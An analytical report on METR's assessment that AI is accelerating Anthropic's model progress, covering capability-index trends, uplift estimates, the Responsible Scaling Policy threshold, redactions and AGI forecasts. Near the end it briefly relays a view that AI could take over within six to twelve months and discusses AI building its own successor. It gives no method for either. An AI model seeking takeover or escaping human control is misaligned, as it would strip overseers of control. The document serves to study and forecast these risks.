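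Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and put the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

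METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based partly on evidence that isn't public. Most of the team thought that progress was about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. This estimate was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

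The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. Success at these tasks can make a model look more useful than it is. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

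The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not uncertainty about how to turn test results into a measure of ability, which matters at least as much.

Anyone building an index of AI capabilities has to assume how difficulty is spread across the tasks, because scores alone don't show how much a model has improved. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test is a small improvement if the newly answered questions are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. When METR varied this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption matters more as models approach perfect scores, as Anthropic's models are doing on many of the benchmarks in the company's index.

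The estimate also fell, to 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep and favour the lower estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its own scores the better guide to real progress and favour the higher estimate.

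Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

A single exceptional model can also make a trend look steeper. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 6 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above it. If a developer normally gains 15 points a year, a one-off gain of 6 extra points makes that year's progress look 1.4 times as fast, but the developer goes back to gaining 15 the following year.

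Mowshowitz accepts that a jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could have explained the data from public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, because they continued along the steeper line. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its latest Haiku model.

There may also have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the trend afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. That acceleration would be smaller than METR's main estimate. The data cover too few models to rule out either version.

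### How much of it is due to AI

To attribute the acceleration to AI, an evaluator has to estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved its models in the same months without AI's help. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators usually look for other inputs that grew faster than before and treat AI as a likely cause of any acceleration those inputs don't explain.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

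METR is most confident about ruling out training compute as the cause. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, but compute was also growing quickly before October 2025, so it can explain faster progress only if its own growth sped up. METR saw Anthropic's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which agrees with Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress. Growth in experiment compute is still a possible cause, and an evaluator could easily mistake its effect for that of AI.

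Hiring may also explain the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. As with compute, hiring can explain the acceleration only if the research staff grew faster than in earlier years or the new recruits were unusually good.

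The most interesting rival explanation is reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason through problems before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. That change is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without any internal data.

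Each company sped up once, by about twofold, but at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because agents in 2024 were not good enough to help much. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both accelerations, and that Anthropic adopted it later. This would also help to explain METR's lower figure for all developers, since the earlier rate for that group already includes OpenAI's speed-up.

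METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. If reinforcement learning doubled the pace in 2025 and AI assistance later became the main cause, the effect of reinforcement learning must have faded as the effect of AI assistance grew. Otherwise the pace would have more than doubled. The effect of reinforcement learning could have faded, because it brings quick gains while developers are increasing its share of their compute, and those gains slow once the share can't grow much more. Or the pace may have risen again during 2026, and the data are too noisy to show it.

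If AI assistance is what keeps Anthropic's progress fast, OpenAI's models should start improving faster for a second time, because OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily too. So far nostalgebraist sees only one acceleration at OpenAI. This is weak evidence against AI assistance as the main cause, because OpenAI's use of agents took off only in the summer of 2026 and any effect on its models would take months to appear.

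### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

The day after the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers around ten times as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first separates algorithms from compute. Researchers improve only the algorithmic part of effective compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speed-up must come from algorithms. Suppose algorithms used to provide two thirds of progress and compute one third. For total progress to double, algorithms must contribute five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If each used to provide half, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share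 of it.

The second step separates researchers' labour from experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic research is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute were enough to offset this. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra reasons that after several months the uplift may need to be about 10.

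This refers to tenfold uplift in a demanding sense, similar to Redwood Research's definition. Cotra compares it to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, and small changes to the assumptions shift it a lot. The table applies the first two steps to three interpretations of METR's results, assuming that algorithms provided two thirds of progress at the old rate. The exponent is the power to which the formula raises labour. Cotra's square root corresponds to 0.5, and the other two values are the ends of Redwood's range.

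| Pace of progress, counting only AI's effect | Pace of algorithmic research | Uplift needed if the exponent is 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times (METR's 1.4, with 80% of the extra due to AI) | 1.5 times | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 1.72 times (METR's 1.9, with 80% of the extra due to AI) | 2.1 times | 2.8 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 2 times (all due to AI) | 2.5 times | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |

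The top row is compatible with the modest estimates of uplift from earlier in 2026, such as Kwa's 2.5. METR's figure for all developers could therefore be right even if Anthropic's researchers are not ten times as productive. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40. If that was right, either its researchers have become about 40 times as productive, which nobody reports, or much of the acceleration has come from something other than AI.

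The third step depends heavily on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. Suppose, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both used to triple each year. Efficiency then rose 1.4-fold every four months. At 2.5 times that pace, it rises 2.5-fold in four months, which leaves it 1.7 times higher than it would otherwise have been. Research becomes harder by the same factor, so keeping up the pace takes 2.5 × 1.7 = 4.3 times as much total effort. If all of that has to come from labour, squaring it gives an uplift of about 19.

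After a full year at the faster pace, the same calculation gives an uplift of about 170, far more than anything Anthropic's staff have described. On these assumptions, AI can't have caused the whole acceleration since October 2025, which supports METR's view that something else started it. If ideas get harder to find only half as quickly, the uplift after four months falls to about 11, close to Cotra's estimate of 10. Her estimate therefore fits if AI became the cause of the acceleration only recently and returns diminish fairly slowly.

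Cotra notes that 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. In October, their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The two figures could match by chance, because both may be far off. The polls might overstate the gain several times over, and the calculation could as easily have produced 4 or 20. Cotra's figure is also closer to a measure of value than of speed, and people in METR's earlier survey reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work.

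### Evidence from other measures

METR's own time horizons have also been growing faster. For years they doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that followed METR's update of its estimates for 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

This doesn't confirm METR's result for Anthropic, because most of the change came too early. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, although it puts the increase at only 40%. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable fraction of their compute on it. If growth stays at tenfold a year or rises after that, it will be much better evidence for the flywheel than the speed-up so far.

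In a separate analysis of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found that two trends, one for older models and one for reasoning models, best fitted three of the measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as older models. The fourth, an index based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Several other curves fitted each of the first three measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

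More recent measurements are limited by the tests themselves. On 20 November, two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR published new evaluations of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. An index is least reliable when models can do almost everything in it, which is also when forecasters most want to know whether improvement is speeding up.

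In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such measures no longer reflect real work. He compares estimates of METR's time horizon, extrapolated from models' ECI scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

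Part of the difference in level is expected, because real tasks come with unclear goals and missing information. The slower growth is a more serious objection. If ability at messy work is improving more slowly than ability at well-specified tasks, a doubled rate on AECI overstates the acceleration in the skills that AGI would need. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI staff may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

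Records of real discoveries avoid the problem of saturated tests because they have no maximum score. A proof or a working attack is also hard to dismiss as the product of training for a test. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery.

Discoveries are still an indirect guide to how fast models are improving. A model that becomes just able to solve a kind of problem, after years of steady progress, may then solve hundreds of them within weeks because people had been collecting those problems for decades. The number of discoveries rises sharply even though the model's ability has grown no faster than before. The number may also rise because more people start looking or spend more compute on each attempt. Discoveries in algorithms are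 the closest measure of the research loop itself, because some of them make the next model cheaper to train.

METR has also studied a public contest of that kind, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It classified the improvements by whether they came from humans or agents. Anyone can check these attributions one improvement at a time, which is impossible with the Anthropic data. But tuning one such model is only a small part of what a laboratory does.

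### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration also matters for policy, because Anthropic has promised to watch for it. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, meeting the threshold requires that overall capabilities are improving, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

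In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. Because research gets harder over time, a doubling by that measure would not mean progress was twice as fast as before.

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

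In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic said in its share offering prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

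Whether that is right depends partly on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the average over the 19 months to October 2025. If those months were slow for Anthropic, an earlier stretch may have been faster, and twice that rate would be further off than it looks from METR's 1.9. But the second condition requires only that AI is plausibly the cause, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets it.

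A threshold of exactly 2 is also hard to apply to a quantity with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Two analysts with the same data could reach opposite conclusions if they assumed different levels of difficulty for the benchmark tasks. For a warning system, it would make more sense to act when the interval includes 2 than to wait until the central estimate passes it.

### Redactions and the share offering

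Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that, as a result, the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

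Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning things that would speed up their work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. The argument for secrecy is convincing for training methods but less so for a figure such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, from which competitors would learn that Anthropic had found improvements but not what they were.

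The redacted evidence might not settle the matter even if it were public. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR's judgement still deserves more weight than the published chart alone, because its staff saw the evidence and could question the researchers who produced it.

The timing gave people another reason for suspicion. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors might well pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast as before. But the same finding strengthens the case for regulating the company, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to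 "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". It is therefore unclear which finding would have benefited Anthropic more.

METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also relies on companies for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether they grant it again.

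Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite these limits, but asks what a meaningful independent evaluation would require. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic, so that lawmakers could see the evidence without Anthropic having to reveal it to competitors.

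## How much weight forecasters should give the feedback argument

Forecasters can represent feedback as a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is six years away at the pace of progress before late 2025. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is that models now improve 1.9 times as fast. If that continues, six years of progress would take about 6 ÷ 1.9 = 3.2 years. Other analyses of the data put the pace between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, or at 1.4 times when they include every developer's models.

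The pace could also change again. The table shows what happens if the extra speed, the amount above the old pace, doubles or halves every year. If the pace is 1.9 times the old pace in the first year, the extra is 0.9. In the second year, the pace would be 2.8 times the old pace if the extra doubles and 1.45 times if it halves.

| Pace in the first year, as a multiple of the old pace | Years to the milestone at a steady pace | If the extra speed doubles every year | If the extra speed halves every year |
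|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

For a milestone this close, the current pace matters more than how it changes later. Raising a steady pace from 1.1 to 2.9 times the baseline brings the date forward by more than three years. At a starting pace of 1.9 times the baseline, the milestone arrives two years sooner if the extra speed doubles every year than if it halves. Later changes matter more for milestones further away. With the same starting pace, a milestone twelve years away at the baseline pace would arrive in 3.3 years if the extra speed doubled every year, and in 10.2 if it halved. Whether the extra speed grows or shrinks depends on whether each improvement helps research more than it makes further research harder.

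The example also assumes that all the work AGI needs speeds up equally, but METR's estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. Suppose three of the six years are other work, such as gathering data on jobs outside AI research, and that this work has to come last and goes no faster than before. The milestone is then 3 ÷ 1.9 + 3 = 4.6 years away, and it would be at least three years away however much the earlier work sped up.

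The old pace is not guaranteed either, because it depended on rapid growth in compute and staff. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expects the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is about 17% a year, so AI compute could keep multiplying only if chips improved or AI took a larger share of that capacity. If models improved at 1.9 times the old pace for a year and at 0.8 times after that, the milestone would take 6.1 years, slightly longer than in the original forecast.

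### Counting the speed-up twice

The most common mistake is to multiply a trend by a speed-up it already includes. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures from spring 2026, the company's capabilities index rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterwards, or 1.86 times as fast. A milestone 93 points above today's best model would be six years away at the old rate and 3.2 years away at the new one. A forecaster who starts from the new rate and multiplies it by 1.86 again to account for feedback gets 54 points a year and puts the milestone only 1.7 years away.

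The speed-up and the old rate also have to come from the same fit. When Anthropic put the break at Opus 4.6 instead, the rate rose by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, and the imaginary milestone was only 1.4 years away. But the steeper line reflected a gain of about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence for the rate in a typical year.

Forecasters can also predict too little progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares recent progress with a period that was mostly after reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who applied it to the 6-point trend would predict about 11 points a year, less than the 14 Epoch had already measured.

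Forecasts based on judgement are harder to correct. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 has already allowed for the help they think AI will give to research. Dividing the remaining time by 1.9 would be valid only if the expert had expected no help. The date should move only if AI turns out to help more or less than the expert expected, and few surveys cover that difference.

### How existing forecasts treat feedback

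*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies heavily on feedback. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by publication, the median forecast of the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028, later than in the scenario, although he still considered 2027 the most likely year.

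AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used METR's time horizons to date the arrival of a superhuman coder, with the added condition that the AI must finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. The AI Futures Project then rebuilt its model. The new version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed less help from AI in the years before full automation. Assumptions about partial automation can therefore move a forecast by years, even among people who agree about most other things.

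The dates soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adopted a new method based on uplift. The method subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing, then estimates how quickly the remainder doubles and extends that trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

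METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change the forecast again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which would be AGI under the definition used here, will exist before 2028.

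METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. It asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

The table above measures something close to six years of progress in two. Only one of its twelve cases reaches that threshold, the one in which the pace starts at 2.9 and the extra speed doubles. The actual threshold may be somewhat lower, since the survey compared future progress with an older and probably slower period. But the two years would have to begin by January 2027.

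The survey also asked what would change people's minds. If AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would change their forecasts much, because many of them already expected it by 2027. These medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

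A much larger panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives later dates. AGI there means a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

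Accounting for the condition by multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, almost six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its definition would also exclude a system that could run an AI laboratory by itself but failed at one other office occupation.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecasts a different event, the arrival of AI that could build its own successor with no human involvement. He puts the chance of this above 60% by the end of 2028. He doesn't expect it in 2026, but thinks a small model might train its successor within a year or two as a proof of concept.

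Clark argues from benchmark trends. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small models, the best agents scored 25–28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. Clark argues that AI may not need radical new ideas, because the field mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This forecast hardly depends on feedback, because it extends existing trends to the point where a model could do the whole job. Feedback would bring that date forward only by making the trends steeper.

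### How earlier predictions have fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantities *AI 2027* had forecast for 2025 were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the story's path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Part of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and so set uplift in early 2025 too high. By late 2025, a member of the project explained, its estimate of uplift had reached about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year. Uplift had risen a good deal, but compared with the original figure it seemed not to have changed.

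Nine months later the same group had the opposite problem, because its forecasts were too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

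Others also underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. He finds their surprise odd because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

These misses are less certain than they look, because nobody has observed the true speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised by a rate 1.3 times the old one. If that is the true rate, Greenblatt's range was about right and nobody was wrong in August.

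Predictions about published test results are easier to check. In spring 2026 Todd calculated that if Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two, it should complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, and he suggested watching for that result. METR's measurement on 8 May was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, but this was already within the range of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts for the end of the year, 3 to 3.5 hours. In September, 80,000 Hours still put the best models at about three hours, so the panel's forecast for December may turn out to be close.

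FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied *AI 2027* before its publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive than forecast, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. FutureSearch says that three of the scenario's authors moved towards its view during 2025 and that two of them "snapped back" in early 2026. It concedes that many of the scenario's details now look uncomfortably accurate.

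Accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right in the long run. When Epoch AI analysed a survey of predictions for 2025, people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it much later were about equally accurate. Both groups can predict next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what follows from them.

### Evidence that would look different if the claim were false

Good evidence for a claim would be unlikely if the claim were false. A report that AI writes 80% of a company's code may be accurate, but it should hardly affect a forecast if the company would report the same figure whether or not its models were improving faster. The next table applies this test to the claim that AI is making models improve much faster than before, starting with the most informative kind of evidence.

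| Kind of evidence | What a forecaster would expect to see if the claim were false |
|---|---|
| Outside audits | Evaluators find the old rate, or trace a faster one to compute or hiring |
| Capability trends | No lasting bend, unless a new training method caused one |
| Randomised trials | Possibly large savings of time, since faster coding need not mean faster progress |
| Surveys of staff | Large gains, because people overestimate how much AI helps them |
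| Share of code written by AI | A high and rising share |
| Statements by executives | Much the same statements |

An outside audit deserves the most weight because it can examine both the rate of progress and its causes. METR's team could have found that Anthropic's progress was ordinary, and more or less expected that result. The redactions make the audit less informative for everyone else.

Capability trends come second because they can show that models are improving faster, but not why. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 came from reasoning models. A third or fourth year of acceleration would be more convincing, since a new method usually gives its largest gains early.

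A trial would be the best evidence on a narrower question, whether AI saves developers time. METR's 2025 trial found that it didn't, though the participants believed it had. But even a perfect trial of programmers would leave out judgement and the compute needed for experiments, and METR had trouble with its second trial because some developers would not work without AI.

Surveys are better when they ask people what they would trade for a model instead of how many times faster it makes them. OpenAI, for example, asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or staff they would give up to use its newest models instead of GPT-5.2. People have less reason to exaggerate when they have to name what they would give up, although this trade was hypothetical.

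The amount of code is slightly more informative because of when it rose. Anthropic reports that code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked for longer by themselves. This timing makes it hard to doubt that AI caused the increase, but it doesn't show whether better models arrived any sooner as a result.

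Executives have reasons to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, since such predictions attract investors and staff. Their statements deserve more weight when they could be penalized for false ones. For example, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold, and a company can be liable for misleading investors. But companies routinely use prospectuses to warn of things that never happen. Dated targets also deserve more weight than general predictions. OpenAI wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and says it has one, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had succeeded.

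### An illustrative Bayesian update

Bayes' rule turns this test into arithmetic. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AI has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast as before. If it has, the forecaster thinks an audit like METR's would have a 60% chance of reaching a similar conclusion to METR's. If it hasn't, the forecaster puts that chance at 15%, because evaluators can misread noisy data or credit AI with the effect of something else.

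In 1,000 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 200 and false in 800. The audit would report a large speed-up in 60% of the true cases and 15% of the false ones, which is 120 cases each. The claim is therefore true in half of the 240 cases with that result, so the forecaster should raise their probability from 20% to 50%.

The result depends on how often a mistaken audit would look like this one. If that happens 30% of the time instead of 15%, there are 240 false cases alongside the 120 true ones, and the forecaster should move only to 33%.

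For the six-year milestone, suppose the pace is a steady 1.9 if the claim is true and 1.1 if it is false. Before the audit, the average waiting time was 0.2 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 5.5, or about 5.0 years. Afterwards it is 4.3 years. The average falls by only eight months, but the chance that the milestone arrives within four years rises from 20% to 50%, which matters more to someone planning for early AGI.

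Forecasters can double-count evidence, just as they can double-count a speed-up. Brinsa stresses that the Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff reported working 12 times as fast measure something different from the audit. But METR also looked at those polls, so a forecaster who has already updated on the audit should update little more on them. Forecasters should also take little more from the many people who changed their forecasts in November, because much of that wave was a reaction to a single report. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

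Suppose the forecaster, now at 50%, reads four more analyses that support the claim and treats each as independent evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:1 to 16:1, or 94%. If all four analyses used the same Anthropic data as the audit, most of that increase would be unjustified.

### The same test for multimodal claims

Most of the familiar evidence for the multimodal claim is weak, because we would expect to see much the same evidence if the claim were false. Google would call world models a stepping stone to AGI whether or not they turned out to be one. Video models would produce increasingly convincing scenes whether they were learning physics or only getting better at predicting pixels. A smooth scaling law for images shows that models get better at images, which skeptics of the claim also accept.

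It is more informative to compare models trained on the same text with and without pictures or video. In the largest such comparison, by Tong and colleagues, adding 520 billion tokens of video and other visual data made almost no difference to text prediction. Training on page images of scientific papers improved reasoning. A forecaster should therefore become more doubtful that ordinary video leads to general intelligence and somewhat more hopeful about pictures that people made to explain things. These models were small, which limits how much a forecaster should change either view.

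OpenAI's decision to fold its robotics team into its main research group is also informative, more so than its earlier praise for video models, because the decision moved people and money. But a shortage of compute could have led OpenAI to the same decision even if video was promising in the long run.

Capability trends offer a weaker check. Leading models began to accept images in 2023, but in Epoch AI's analysis, three of four capability measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived a year later. If images had greatly improved general ability, the measures would probably have accelerated earlier. An earlier acceleration could have gone unnoticed, though, because developers were changing many other things and the measures include few tests of physical understanding.

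Forecasters also risk counting the effect of multimodal training twice. Developers have trained their main models on images for years, so the recent trend already includes whatever the images contributed. A forecaster who adds a bonus for multimodal training needs a reason to expect a larger contribution than before. No measurement yet supports that expectation for AGI defined by cognitive work. If the definition includes manual work, the forecast should treat progress in vision and control as a separate requirement, and the date depends on whichever requirement takes longest.

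### The case for giving feedback heavy weight

Forecasters no longer need to assume an intelligence explosion to arrive at an early date. Lifland and colleagues projected that "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, would keep improving at its recent rate without accelerating further. On that basis, they forecast a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027, and extrapolating the uplift its staff reported gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but none of them relies on feedback getting stronger.

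When the group added further automation, the date moved to February 2027. It moved later again when they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in a typical simulated history that reaches 1.7.

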